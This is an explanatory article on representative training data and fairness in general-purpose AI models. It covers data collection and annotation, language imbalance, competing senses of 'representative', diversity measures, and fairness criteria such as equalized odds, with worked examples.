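# Representative training data and fairness-aware design in general-purpose AI

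## How a general-purpose model is trained and where people enter its data

Developers train a general-purpose AI model on a broad collection of text, images or other data, and people use it for many different tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The same model may help a nurse in Lagos word a letter, check a student's essay in Ohio and draw a wedding for somebody in Jakarta. Its users differ in language, dialect, culture, sex, race, income and opinion. So do the people whose words and pictures went into it, but as a group they are far more English-speaking and Western than the world's population.

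Training data is representative, in the loosest sense, when it properly includes the people a model should serve. Stricter senses of the term conflict with each other. Fairness-aware design is the broader effort to keep a model from working badly for some groups or treating them worse, through choices about the data, the training and the finished product.

### From web pages to a chatbot

Developers build these models by deep learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following handwritten rules. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 government summit, divides the work into stages, from data collection to updates after release. People enter the data at nearly every stage, but they are rarely the same people from one stage to the next.

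**Collection.** Developers choose the sources of the training data. They gather text and pictures from the internet, largely with programs that copy web pages automatically, and add books, computer code and whatever they can license. The contributors are people who have put something online, such as journalists, shopkeepers, forum regulars and Wikipedia editors, and hardly any of them wrote with a language model in mind.

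**Filtering.** Much of the collected text is spam, boilerplate or duplicate pages. Developers remove duplicates and harmful material, and sometimes try to improve the balance of topics and sources. They also use a rule or classifier, called a quality filter, to select which documents to keep. Someone defines good text for that filter, often by choosing examples, and that person's taste then applies to an enormous number of pages.

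Before a language model processes text, a separate component called the tokenizer cuts it into units from a fixed list. Developers usually build this list by counting which strings of characters appear most often in a sample of text. A common English word tends to get its own unit, while a word from a language that is rare in the sample may be split into many pieces. The people whose writing the developer chose for the sample therefore influence the list without knowing it.

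**Pretraining** is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next unit. The training algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next unit and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal parts influence one another, to reduce the error slightly. Image generators learn from captioned pictures, commonly by removing noise that the training procedure has added. According to Bengio and colleagues, pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

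Nobody judges individual sentences during pretraining, so what a model learns depends on the proportions in its data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from translation. One English–German collection contained "der Ingenieur", the masculine word for an engineer, 75 times as often as the feminine "die Ingenieurin". A system that learns from such text may use the masculine word whenever the English sentence doesn't specify the engineer's sex.

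**Post-training.** Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training shapes how it answers. Annotators, who are paid to label data or compare answers, write examples of good replies for the model to train on. They also mark the better of two replies to the same request. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores replies, and then adjusts the main model towards replies that score well. For mathematics and code, an automatic correctness check can replace the annotator's opinion.

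It is not always easy to find out who the annotators are. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a mostly hidden workforce that outsourcing firms hire on contracts with few protections, with many of the workers in low- and middle-income countries. They may live far from both the developer and the eventual user, and they may lack the background to recognise a joke or a sarcastic remark. The developer sets the standard they apply, because it writes the instructions, picks the firm and decides what to do when annotators disagree.

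Developers increasingly use another model to do part of this work. They generate synthetic examples, or train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, which is called distillation. This saves labour but adds no data from new people, and any bias in the older model can carry over to the new one.

**Deployment.** A company then builds a product around the model. It may add filters that block certain requests and replies, tools such as web search, and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. These instructions might limit the model to banking questions or require it to vary the people in the pictures it draws. A handful of employees can write a system prompt that affects every conversation in the product. They may not work for the company that trained the model, since many customer-service chatbots run on another company's model. After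 release, developers collect feedback and use it for updates, so heavy users influence the next version more than people who have never used the product.

Millions of people contribute data to general-purpose models, but few have a say in how that data is used or what safeguards are applied. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), and they make many of these decisions internally. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models that year, those in China produced 35, and those in the rest of the world produced 13. Outsiders can seldom check what data a model was trained on. Some developers publish a great deal about their methods, but Bengio and colleagues describe disclosure about training data as limited and inconsistent overall.

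### Why one model for everyone is a different problem

Much of the older research on fairness concerns classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories for a single purpose. One example is a program that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The United Nations panel reports that AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for the disease. The designers of such a tool know who the patients are, what counts as a mistake and roughly how serious a mistake is. They can collect photographs from the clinics where the tool will run, count missed cases by sex or age, and work to improve results for the group with the worst figure before anyone relies on the tool.

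The developer of a general-purpose model cannot draw up that list. People will ask the model for poems, contracts, code and advice about a rash. The panel cites an estimate that one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness, though these products are not built as medical devices. Without a fixed task or population, the developer has no single error to count and no obvious list of groups to count it for.

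A general-purpose model uses the same weights for every group's requests, and pretraining adjusts those weights to lower the average error over the whole dataset. Text that makes up a thousandth of the data has, very roughly, a thousandth of the influence on that average. Sharing weights can still help small groups. A model that has learned arithmetic or anatomy from English text can often apply some of it in Swahili, which a separate Swahili model with little data could not do. But sharing causes problems when the right answer for the majority is wrong for someone else. Fixing the model for one group can also affect others. A clinic can retrain its own eye classifier without changing anyone else's, whereas changing shared weights to help Amharic speakers may also alter the model's answers in English.

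Finally, a bias in a general-purpose model can affect people across many organizations. An applicant whose name is marked down by one employer's screening program can try the next employer, but if forty employers rent the same model, the applicant may meet the same bias forty times. The *International AI Safety Report* raises this as a risk of market concentration, where a bias in one widely used model could cause failures across several industries at once. This is a scenario rather than a documented event, and a good fix to a shared model would also reach everyone. Still, such wide use makes the developer's choices matter far more than those of any single clinic or employer.

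### Three kinds of unfair outcome

People use "bias" for at least three different things here, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The model works less well for some people than for others. The 2025 report gives a hypothetical example in which a model meant to support expectant mothers in rural Malawi does not work as expected because its data came from mothers in urban Canada. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia.

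A model can lead to unequal decisions about people who may never use it themselves. For example, when an employer uses a model to sort CVs, applicants with similar records can fare differently because of their names. Studies in the *International AI Safety Report* often found a preference for names typical of White women over names typical of Black women. Black men fared worst in some tests and Hispanic men in others.

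*Demeaning or absent portrayal.* Image generators tend to draw a man when asked for a pilot and a woman when asked for a hairdresser. When the request gives no age, they mostly draw adults between 18 and 40, so older people rarely appear. These pictures repeat stereotypes about who belongs where to a very large audience, even though no particular person has lost a job or received a bad answer.

More data from Ethiopia might well improve the model's answers about Ethiopia, but it would not obviously help a job applicant, because a model can read a CV without error and still rank it by the applicant's name.

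### How uneven the raw material is

The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) compares the number of web addresses in each language with the number of speakers. It finds that English alone accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, though English speakers, even counting everyone who learned it at school, are a much smaller share of the world's population. Languages of wealthy countries are plentiful online, while languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries are scarce, even some with hundreds of millions of speakers.

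A count of addresses is a crude measure of training data, because one address may hold a single line and another a whole novel, and because developers filter and reweight what they collect. But there is little reason to think that these later steps correct the imbalance on their own. In a companion piece, *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) add that English supplies a disproportionate share of the high-quality text behind the leading models.

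Many languages have very little text on the web. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and the United Nations panel cites an estimate that a little over 1,000 have the social, digital and data foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI systems. That estimate is encouraging because it suggests AI could include more languages than the small fraction that current models and tests reflect. Efforts to collect more language data respond to this gap in coverage.

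Some knowledge barely reaches the web. The *International AI Safety Report* cites oral traditions, which digitised books and online text cannot capture, and sign languages. Most sign-language datasets cover American Sign Language, so they are of limited use to people who use Arabic Sign Language.

Feedback from users probably adds to the imbalance. Mahler and colleagues report that, as of May 2025, visits to ChatGPT per internet user were nearly 50 times higher in high-income than in low-income countries. Part of the difference between countries reflects a preference for other services, as in China, but even when several services are counted, fewer than 10% of working-age people use them in most of sub-Saharan Africa. A developer who improves a model by studying its users will therefore learn mostly about people the web already covers well.

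### What the international reviews found about bias

The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* concluded, in a section on bias, that general-purpose systems frequently show bias by race, gender, culture, age, disability and political opinion. It traced the causes to eight points in a system's development and use, from the choice of data sources and the annotators' backgrounds to the tests that developers use and the feedback they collect afterwards. Unbalanced data was a major cause, but there were others. For instance, content filters that a company adds to block certain answers can give a model a political bias.

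The evidence behind these findings was patchy. Researchers had studied gender and race far more than age or disability; at one leading conference on fairness in 2023, papers were twice as likely to deal with race and gender as with age. The report called the evidence on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups early and inconclusive. It also noted subtler, recently discovered effects, such as different responses to different English dialects.

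The 2025 report found that technical methods for reducing bias had brought substantial improvements, but that none worked reliably and some created new problems. The best-known example of a new problem came from Google's Gemini, which drew women of colour as United States senators of the 1800s and gave German soldiers of the Second World War a mix of ethnicities. An attempt to make its pictures more diverse had probably not allowed for historical requests. Some researchers described an unavoidable trade-off between fairness and accuracy, privacy and efficiency, while several empirical studies found that reducing bias often reduced accuracy only slightly.

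The 2026 edition contains much less on bias. Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and a footnote lists bias among the subjects that the earlier edition had also covered. They expressly leave broader concerns such as fairness to other assessments, including that of the United Nations panel, so the narrower scope does not reflect a finding that the problem had gone away. The edition still has a short passage on uneven performance. An evaluation across 83 languages found substantially lower results for languages with non-Latin scripts and for those with little digital text. Models also recalled facts about poorer countries less accurately, and their recommendations tended to leave out disadvantaged places. The review covers evidence published before December 2025, so newer models may well score higher.

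In July 2026, the United Nations panel reported growing evidence that poorly designed or tested systems contribute to discriminatory outcomes, and that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. It also found that research on the effects of AI comes mostly from high-income, English-language settings. There thus tends to be less research on how models treat the groups that are least represented in their training data.

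## What "representative" means for training data

A developer who calls a dataset representative may mean any of several things, and some of them conflict. In four papers from 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller identified six uses of "representative sample" in everyday writing, scientific papers and the statistical literature. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, applied these meanings to machine learning and looked for them in 140 papers that introduced new datasets at two large conferences in 2021. Corpus linguists, who study language through large collections of text, also disagree about the term. Egbert, Biber and Gray (2022), in *Approaches to Representativeness in Previous Corpus Linguistic Research*, describe ten conceptions in their field.

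### Six senses of the term

Sometimes calling data "representative" is *unsupported acclaim*. The paper introducing one set of questions about dates and events calls its sample of Wikipedia passages "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information", with no argument for it. An older case is ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. For years researchers assumed, mostly without saying so, that a program that did well on it would do well on photographs in general.

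A second meaning is the *absence of selective forces*, which means that nothing in the collection process favoured one kind of item over another. For this reason, a team that gathered reader comments from a German news site kept all of them, whatever the topic. More often, researchers use this sense to admit that their data is not representative. The makers of a brain-imaging dataset at Tufts University warned that their volunteers were mostly of student age, and largely White and Asian, because recruitment took place on campus. Web text has the same fault on a much larger scale. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) describes real training collections as convenience samples, meaning that developers take what is easy to reach.

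A dataset is a *miniature* when each group has the same share of it as of the target population, which is the people or uses the dataset is supposed to stand for. For example, one collection of photographs has many pictures of common animal families and few of rare ones, and its makers defend this as matching the true distribution in the wild.

A *typical case* is a single item that stands for a whole group. To test whether language models treat patients' pain differently by race and sex, one team picked the ten most common first names in each group. This is convenient but reveals little about how the models treat people with unusual names. The choice of a typical case can also depend on who the researcher has in mind. For their 1929 study *Middletown*, Helen and Robert Lynd chose Muncie, Indiana, to be "as representative as possible of contemporary American life", but they left the city's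 Black residents out of their results.

*Coverage* means that the data contains enough examples of every relevant group, whatever its share of the population. For one collection of spoken words, its makers tried to include as many languages as they could extract from Common Voice, a public archive of recordings, without trying to match the number of people who speak each one.

Finally, the term can be a *label for a sampling method* that the author specifies later. A developer might write "a representative sample of news pages" and then explain that they drew one page in a hundred at random from each of 200 sites. Kruskal and Mosteller preferred this use because the reader can check the procedure instead of relying on the word "representative".

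Coverage was the most common claim about content in the 2021 papers. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found it in 61% of the dataset papers at one conference and 84% at the other, compared with 14% and 31% for the miniature. Many papers used more than one sense of "representative", which can be a problem because a dataset with good coverage is usually a poor miniature.

### Miniature against coverage

Suppose a population has four groups and a developer can afford 10,000 examples. The developer could copy the population's proportions or guarantee every group at least 500 examples.

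| Group | Share of population | Examples in a perfect miniature | Examples with a minimum of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 9,000 | 8,100 |
| B | 9% | 900 | 900 |
| C | 0.9% | 90 | 500 |
| D | 0.1% | 10 | 500 |

The sample matches the population's proportions exactly, but it contains only ten examples from group D. If D's dialect has twenty common expressions unique to it, and each example contains one of them, at least half of the expressions are missing. No training method can recover them from this data. Setting a minimum of 500 examples per group solves that problem and reduces group A's examples by a tenth.

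The minimum also distorts averages. If 10% of people in A, B and C use a certain word, but 90% of people in D do, the overall figure is 10.08% in the population and about the same in the miniature, but 14% in the dataset with the minimum. Someone who knows the true shares can correct the estimate by counting each example from D as a fiftieth of an example, but a model trained on the raw data will overestimate how common the word is.

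The problem with the miniature here is that it contains too few examples from group D. A miniature of ten billion examples would contain ten million from that group, which might be plenty. Accuracy depends on a group's size in a more complicated way than a fixed minimum would suggest, but a share that seems far too small in a small dataset may be adequate in a very large one.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compared the two ideals using data from the 2018 American Community Survey, run by the US Census Bureau. They trained a linear regression, a simple statistical model, to predict workers' incomes from nine facts, including age, education, race and weekly hours worked. They had records for 195,665 workers in California. In each of five rounds, they set aside a fifth of the records for testing and drew samples of 31,306 people from the rest.

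For the miniature, they divided people into 54 cells by sex, nine race categories and three age bands, and sampled each cell in proportion. For coverage, they tried two methods. One favoured people with few close neighbours in the data, so unusual combinations of age, work and background came up more often. The other favoured sets of people who differed from one another.

| Training data | Prediction error in California | Gap in predicted incomes, White and Native American workers |
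|---|---|---|
| All available training data | 0.7912 | 0.2286 |
| Miniature | 0.7915 | 0.2401 |
| Coverage, favouring unusual people | 0.8321 | 0.1637 |
| Coverage, favouring differences | 0.7989 | 0.2144 |

The model trained on the miniature did almost exactly as well as one trained on five times as much data. Favouring unusual people in the sample raised the error by about 5% and cut the gap by about a third. The order reversed outside California, where the model trained on unusual people beat the miniature model in 41 of 50 places (the other 49 states and Puerto Rico), with an average improvement of 4%. Training on data from Massachusetts instead gave the same pattern.

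The result from other states matters most for general-purpose AI, because a developer rarely knows where people will use the model. I am more cautious about the fairness result.

The gap measures how much predicted incomes depend on a person's group, so a model could narrow it by predicting worse for everyone. The same model also improved on a second measure, which compares people with equal true incomes, but neither measures the error for Native American workers alone. They made up 0.9% of the California data, or about 280 people in each miniature. A linear model with nine inputs also has to compromise between groups more than a large neural network might.

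Varied data doesn't always include a variety of people either, since two photographs of men can differ greatly in light and background. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite an experiment in which a program chose image collections for maximum visual variety, and the balance of men and women did not necessarily improve.

### Why no dataset is a miniature in every respect

The idea that a sample should be a perfect miniature of a population is as old as survey sampling. In 1895 Anders Nicolai Kiaer, who directed Norway's statistical office, proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a well-chosen part of a country could replace a full count. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces what followed, including objections from colleagues who thought the idea dangerous. Kiaer compared the sample and the country to a small barrel and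 a large one. If scoops taken in every direction from both show the same mixture, he argued, studying the small barrel more closely will reveal what is in the large one.

A sample can match the population on each characteristic separately and still get the combinations wrong. For example, a town might have 50 men and 50 women, with ten of each over 65. A dataset of 50 men and 50 women, 20 of them over 65, would match the town on sex and on age even if all 20 older people were men. A model trained on that dataset would have no examples of older women, though some may rely on it.

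To prevent this, the sampler has to match the joint distribution, meaning the share of every combination of characteristics. These combinations multiply quickly. Two sexes, five age bands, nine race categories, fifty states and four levels of education make 18,000 cells, so a dataset of 10,000 people must leave at least 8,000 of them empty. Adding religion, dialect and disability would multiply the number of cells again. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard used only three characteristics in their own miniature to avoid cells that were too small. A team that tried to balance the people in ImageNet could balance only one attribute at a time, because combinations such as race and sex left too few pictures.

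The list of characteristics also has no natural end. Chasalow and Levy describe a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a group tries to assemble a congress that represents everyone on Earth. One member could stand for cattlemen, Uruguayans, men with red beards or people who sit in armchairs. The group finds that only the whole world would be a perfect congress. Anyone who builds a dataset therefore has to choose which characteristics matter, which is partly a moral choice.

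### From a representative sample to a representative method

In 1934 Jerzy Neyman conceded that a "generally representative sample" was hard to define and proposed to define a representative method instead. In the theory that grew from this work, groups may have unequal chances of selection, as long as the sampler knows those chances. The sampler can then use them to weight the data and get sound estimates for the population. The lopsided dataset with 500 people from group D would qualify, so coverage and accuracy need not conflict when the goal is to estimate averages.

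Early builders of text collections could come close to this standard. A 1993 paper by the linguist Douglas Biber, reprinted in the teaching text *Corpus representativeness and balance*, describes how the makers of the Lancaster-Oslo/Bergen corpus worked. The population they sampled from was all English text published in the United Kingdom in 1961. They had catalogues of that year's books and periodicals, divided the texts into fifteen categories, and sampled within each.

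Nobody has a catalogue of everything people write online. A developer can count how much of a web collection is in Portuguese and give Portuguese more weight, but can't work out how likely a particular nurse's blog was to enter the collection, or how many similar nurses never wrote one. Reweighting therefore corrects only for what the developer can count, and doesn't remove the other selective forces that affect whose writing is in the collection.

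### When accurate data is the wrong standard

Even a perfect sample describes the past. Chasalow and Levy illustrate the problem with a dispute over life insurance in the United States in the 1880s. Insurers charged Black customers the same premiums as White customers but paid them only two-thirds of the benefit. They defended this by citing the 1870 census and other figures that showed higher death rates among Black Americans, and they argued that the difference would always exist.

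Campaigners won laws against the practice in several Northern states from 1884 onwards. They argued that figures from the years around slavery could not represent a free future, and that equal treatment was a right whatever the figures were. Better data could have settled the first argument, but it was irrelevant to the second.

Both arguments apply to training data. Translation data in which engineers are nearly always men may accurately record what people wrote, but a developer can still refuse to reproduce that pattern in a model's translations. In *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) want developers to balance text from different social groups, partly so that groups can portray themselves. But they accept that a model trained on a perfectly balanced collection of English could still produce racist text, because some English text is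 racist. They propose giving more weight to groups or outlooks that society wants to encourage. That may be right, but the dataset would no longer be a miniature of any real population, and someone would have to decide what society wants.

Being in the data is also different from having a say in it. In 1862 an American farming magazine asked readers in every town to choose a man of good judgement to report on local crops, and the new Department of Agriculture soon adopted the system. Neighbours chose these reporters because they were not typical farmers. In the 1920s, after problems with accuracy, the department asked farmers to report only on their own farms, and it later moved to random sampling. This made the sample more like the farming population, but it also ended long relationships with volunteers, and the figures now served government planning more than the farmers.

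A person whose forum posts end up in a web collection is like the randomly sampled farmer. The posts may improve how a model handles that person's dialect, but they give the person no say. Some groups may reasonably prefer to be left out, especially where better data makes surveillance easier. Chasalow and Levy mention a 2019 workshop titled "Please Don't Include Us".

### Representative of whom?

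European law requires "sufficiently representative" data for some AI systems, but nobody can judge whether a dataset is representative without specifying the population it should represent. Biber made the same point about text collections in 1993. That population is unusually hard to specify for general-purpose models. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that their training data has no identifiable target population, because a body of text isn't a database of people and their characteristics.

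Grieve and colleagues take a more useful approach, which is to think of a population of texts. They define a variety of language by who produces it, in what setting and in which period, so "Scottish novels by women from the twentieth century" is one variety and "English" is a much larger one. Every collection represents some variety, even if nobody chose it. There is evidence that the unchosen variety favors certain places. *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others* (2024) reports that two families of models predicted English social-media posts consistently better for some places than for others.

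A developer planning a dataset of a trillion words has to choose which population it should represent. The speakers of one language might make up 3% of the world's people, write 0.1% of the text online and account for 0.3% of a chatbot's users.

If the target is everyone who writes online, the language gets a billion words. Raw web data already comes fairly close to this target. That is the target's main flaw, because it leaves out people who don't write online and makes the existing imbalance the standard. It also matters whether the developer counts words or writers. Counting words gives someone with 5,000 forum posts far more weight than someone with one, but counting each writer equally would require knowing who wrote what.

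If the target is current users, the share triples to three billion words. A developer can check this population against its own records, but people whom the product serves badly tend to stay away, which lowers their share of the next dataset. Job applicants whose CVs a model reads would not count at all unless they also used it. The lexicographers Sue Atkins, Jeremy Clear and Nicholas Ostler pointed out in 1992, writing about text collections, that the language people produce differs from the language they receive. Users with a rash type short, worried questions, but to answer them a model needs to have read what dermatologists write.

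Taking all living people as the target raises the figure to 30 billion words, possibly more than exists in digital form. For small languages, this target fails in the same way as the four-group example, even though it sounds like the fairest choice. A language with 1,000 speakers would get about 125,000 words out of the trillion, roughly one novel. A sample that matched all human language use would also consist largely of conversation, some of it by small children, with very little about tax law or chemistry. People who favour this target probably want everyone's needs to count equally. That depends on how well the model works for them, and equal shares of data per person won't ensure it.

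The last candidate is all intended uses. The developer counts requests and asks what the model must have learned to answer them. This doesn't give the imaginary language a fixed share of the data. If its speakers will ask about medicine, the dataset needs enough medical text that they can use, even if few doctors write in that language. The weakness of this approach is that a general-purpose model has unlimited uses. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) argues similarly that no test dataset can measure "general" ability, because any real dataset is limited and somebody designed it. A list of intended uses is likewise limited to what the developer thought of.

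None of the four works alone for pretraining. The most defensible goal is probably coverage, with the groups taken from all living people and the topics from a written list of uses. That list will be incomplete, but outsiders can criticise it. For a test set meant to show how often customers get a wrong answer, a miniature of current users is the right choice. *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* (2023) recommends defining the population before collecting any training or test data, and the population can differ between the two.

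### Diversity is a different property

People often use "diverse" and "representative" as synonyms. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, 2021) distinguishes three concepts of diversity, and only one involves matching a population. The paper's example is a population with 40% in group A and 20% each in B, C and D.

*Egalitarian* diversity is highest when all groups are the same size, here 25% each. A common measure is Shannon entropy, which is the sum of each group's share times the logarithm of that share, with the sign reversed. With natural logarithms, four equal groups score 1.39. An exact miniature of the population scores 1.33, so it is slightly less diverse in this sense. In the census experiment, the miniature scored 1.18 on race, while the two coverage samples scored 1.82 and 1.94.

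Entropy takes no account of which group is which. A dataset with 60% from A, 20% each from B and C and nobody from D scores 0.95. Swap A and D, and the score is still 0.95. *Representative* diversity does distinguish the two: the dataset dominated by A is closer to the population, with differences that add up to 40 percentage points against 80. (Fazelpour and De-Arteaga's text has this the other way round, apparently by a slip.)

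*Normic* diversity takes account of power. If A has long dominated public life and D has long been shut out, the dataset full of D's members may count as the more diverse one because it departs from the usual pattern. Developers who add text from a neglected community often have this kind of diversity in mind, but comparing the result with census shares does not measure it.

### Measuring diversity

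Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose makers presented them as more diverse. Only 52.9% came with an explanation of why diverse data was needed. "Diverse" could refer to weather, verbs, styles of dress or the personalities of annotators. Even when two teams meant the same thing, they measured it differently. For example, one dataset of street scenes or crowds might divide the weather into three categories and another into nine.

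Drawing on the social sciences, Zhao and colleagues recommend that a dataset's makers first define the kind of diversity they want, then choose something observable that indicates it, and then test whether the indicator is consistent and measures the right thing. The makers can repeat the collection to see whether the same diversity appears, or compare the result with an established measure. The makers of almost half of the datasets relied on a model's performance instead, which is weak evidence because a model can score well by exploiting shortcuts in the data.

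They apply this to Segment Anything, a dataset of 11 million photographs with the outlines of objects marked. Its makers wanted geographical diversity and, unlike most teams, defined it, using country and national income. A program identified the country from place names in each picture's caption, but "Georgia" could mean the country or the American state. Counting by country also hides differences within a country. A thousand pictures of wealthy districts in Lagos would count as a thousand pictures of Nigeria.

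For text, Nguyen and Ploeger (2025), in *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP*, recommend borrowing from ecology, where researchers separate the number of species (richness) from the balance between them (evenness) and how much they differ (disparity). Separating these measures shows that a bigger dataset is not necessarily more diverse, contrary to a common belief. For example, a dataset might have 100 documents, 25 on each of four topics, including football. Adding 899 documents about football and one about beekeeping raises richness from four topics to five but lowers evenness, because football goes from a quarter of the data to 92%.

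Many researchers measure variety by turning sentences into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and calculating the distances between them. Nguyen and Ploeger point out that embeddings may work less well for some dialects, and that an average distance doesn't show what the data lacks. They also warn against maximising any such score, since irrelevant text can be very diverse. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) finds that papers still often leave their definition of diversity unclear.

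The social side is the hardest to measure. Nguyen and Ploeger want researchers to consider who wrote the data, but most web pages don't record their author's age, sex, race or income. A developer can ask contributors when it commissions a small dataset, but it would have to guess for billions of existing pages, and guesses are very unreliable for small groups. Suppose a group makes up 1% of authors, and a program that identifies its members from their writing is right 95% of the time for members and non-members alike. Among 10,000 authors, it will correctly flag 95 of the 100 members and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 non-members. The group will then appear to make up 5.9% of authors, although about five in six of those flagged don't belong to it.

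If the developer knows the error rates, it can correct the total, but it still won't know which documents the group wrote. The error rates may also vary by dialect. Language models might guess more accurately. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which ChatGPT, Claude and other models easily inferred personal characteristics from Reddit profiles. A developer could try this on its whole training set, but it would then be profiling millions of people by race or sex, without their consent, to check whether the data included their groups.

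## What fairness means when one model serves many populations

A developer who knew exactly which groups its data contained would still have to decide what to equalise between them. Researchers have turned the main answers into formulas, mostly for programs that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to interview a job applicant. These formulas are much less suited to chatbots.

### The main criteria

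Suppose every applicant is either qualified or unqualified, and the program selects or rejects each one. That gives four counts for each group: qualified people selected (true positives, or TP), unqualified people selected (false positives, FP), qualified people rejected (false negatives, FN) and unqualified people rejected (true negatives, TN). Three common fairness criteria differ in which ratios of these counts must be equal across groups.

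| Criterion | What must match across groups |
|---|---|
| Equal selection rates (demographic parity) | Selection rate: (TP + FP) ÷ all applicants |
| Equal error rates (equalized odds) | True positive rate: TP ÷ (TP + FN), and false positive rate: FP ÷ (FP + TN) |
| Equal precision | Precision: TP ÷ (TP + FP) |

Selection rates can be equal across groups regardless of who is qualified. Under equal error rates, group membership does not affect a qualified person's chance of selection, or an unqualified person's. Equal precision matters most to the employer, because it means a selected applicant is equally likely to be qualified whichever group they come from.

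*Counterfactual fairness* concerns a single person instead of a group average. The decision should be the same as it would have been if that person had belonged to another group:

P(selected if in group A, for this person) = P(selected if in group B, for this person)

Nobody can observe how a model would have treated the same person had they belonged to another group. Testers often swap the name on a CV and compare the results, but if a woman had grown up as a man, her CV might also list a different school, sport and first job. For this reason, Anthis and colleagues criticise language-model tests that only change the wording of a prompt.

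Under the *worst-group performance* criterion, the developer calculates accuracy for each group and picks the model whose lowest figure is highest. Accuracy need not be equal across groups. Suppose one model is right 70% of the time for both groups, and another is right 95% of the time for one and 74% for the other. The developer would pick the second, which is less equal but more accurate for both groups. Developers can aim for this by giving small groups more weight in training.

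### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose a program screens two groups of 1,000 applicants each. The base rate, meaning the share of applicants who are qualified, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. In each group, the program finds 80% of the qualified people, and 80% of the people it selects are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 160 |
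| Unqualified and selected | 100 | 40 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

An unqualified person in group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one in group B. This follows from an identity that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017. Write p for the base rate, n for the number of applicants, TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, and PPV for precision. The program selects TPR × p × n qualified people. For each of them it also selects (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV unqualified people, which here is one for every four. Dividing the number of unqualified people selected by all the unqualified applicants, (1 − p) × n, gives:

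FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for group B. The last two factors are the same for both groups by design, so the false positive rates must differ whenever the base rates do. The only useful exception is a program that never selects an unqualified person.

If the employer raised the false positive rate in group B to 20%, it would select 160 unqualified people there alongside the 160 qualified ones, and precision would fall to 50%. To equalize selection rates instead, the employer might select 350 people from each group, since 700 of the 2,000 are qualified. Even if it knew exactly who was qualified, it would then have to turn away 150 qualified people from group A and take 150 unqualified people from group B.

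Which criterion to relax depends on whom the errors harm. In hiring, a false positive helps the applicant. In Chouldechova's case, programs that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, a false positive can keep someone in jail, so the same figures would harm group A. The choice also depends on whether the base rates are trustworthy. If past managers underrated people from group B, some of the 800 "unqualified" applicants were actually qualified, and no formula based on the managers' records can detect this.

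### Why a general-purpose model fits the criteria badly

The error rates and precision require a correct answer to compare with the program's decision, and a request for a wedding speech has none. A tester can still count something, such as how many stories have a female hero, but then has to decide what the count should be. Anthis and colleagues note that it is unsettled whether half the pictures in a search for "CEO" should show women, or whether the share of women should match that among actual chief executives where the user lives.

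The lack of a fixed population is another obstacle. A program might have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% for every group in every town. In a town where half of each group is qualified, its precision is 80% for both groups. In a town where 50% of group A and 20% of group B are qualified, its precision is 80% for group A and 50% for group B. The same program is therefore fair in the first town and unfair in the second if fairness requires equal precision.

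Voria, De Lucia and colleagues (2026) note in *Bias Ahead* that unfairness in free text can lie in tone, framing or omissions, which standard metrics miss. They put 500 questions on sensitive topics, such as religion and mental health, three times each to three small open models, and judged all 4,500 answers by hand. The answers were often factually correct but did not address the ethical or personal side of the question. The study did not compare groups of users, so this finding is more about tact than unequal treatment. The study does show that grading free text takes a lot of human judgement.

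Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem but create another. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) gives a model a short story about two people and asks which of them did something. In half the cases, the story doesn't contain the answer, so the model should choose "unknown". *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) tested six models on stories that combine race with gender or with social class. The models chose "unknown" so reliably in the unclear cases that the group metrics had little left to measure.

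The models showed bias when the story contained the answer. On questions about race and class, they were more accurate when the right answer fitted a stereotype. On questions about race and gender, five of the six models were more accurate when the right answer contradicted one. A single average over both sets could make the models look unbiased because these opposite errors could cancel out.

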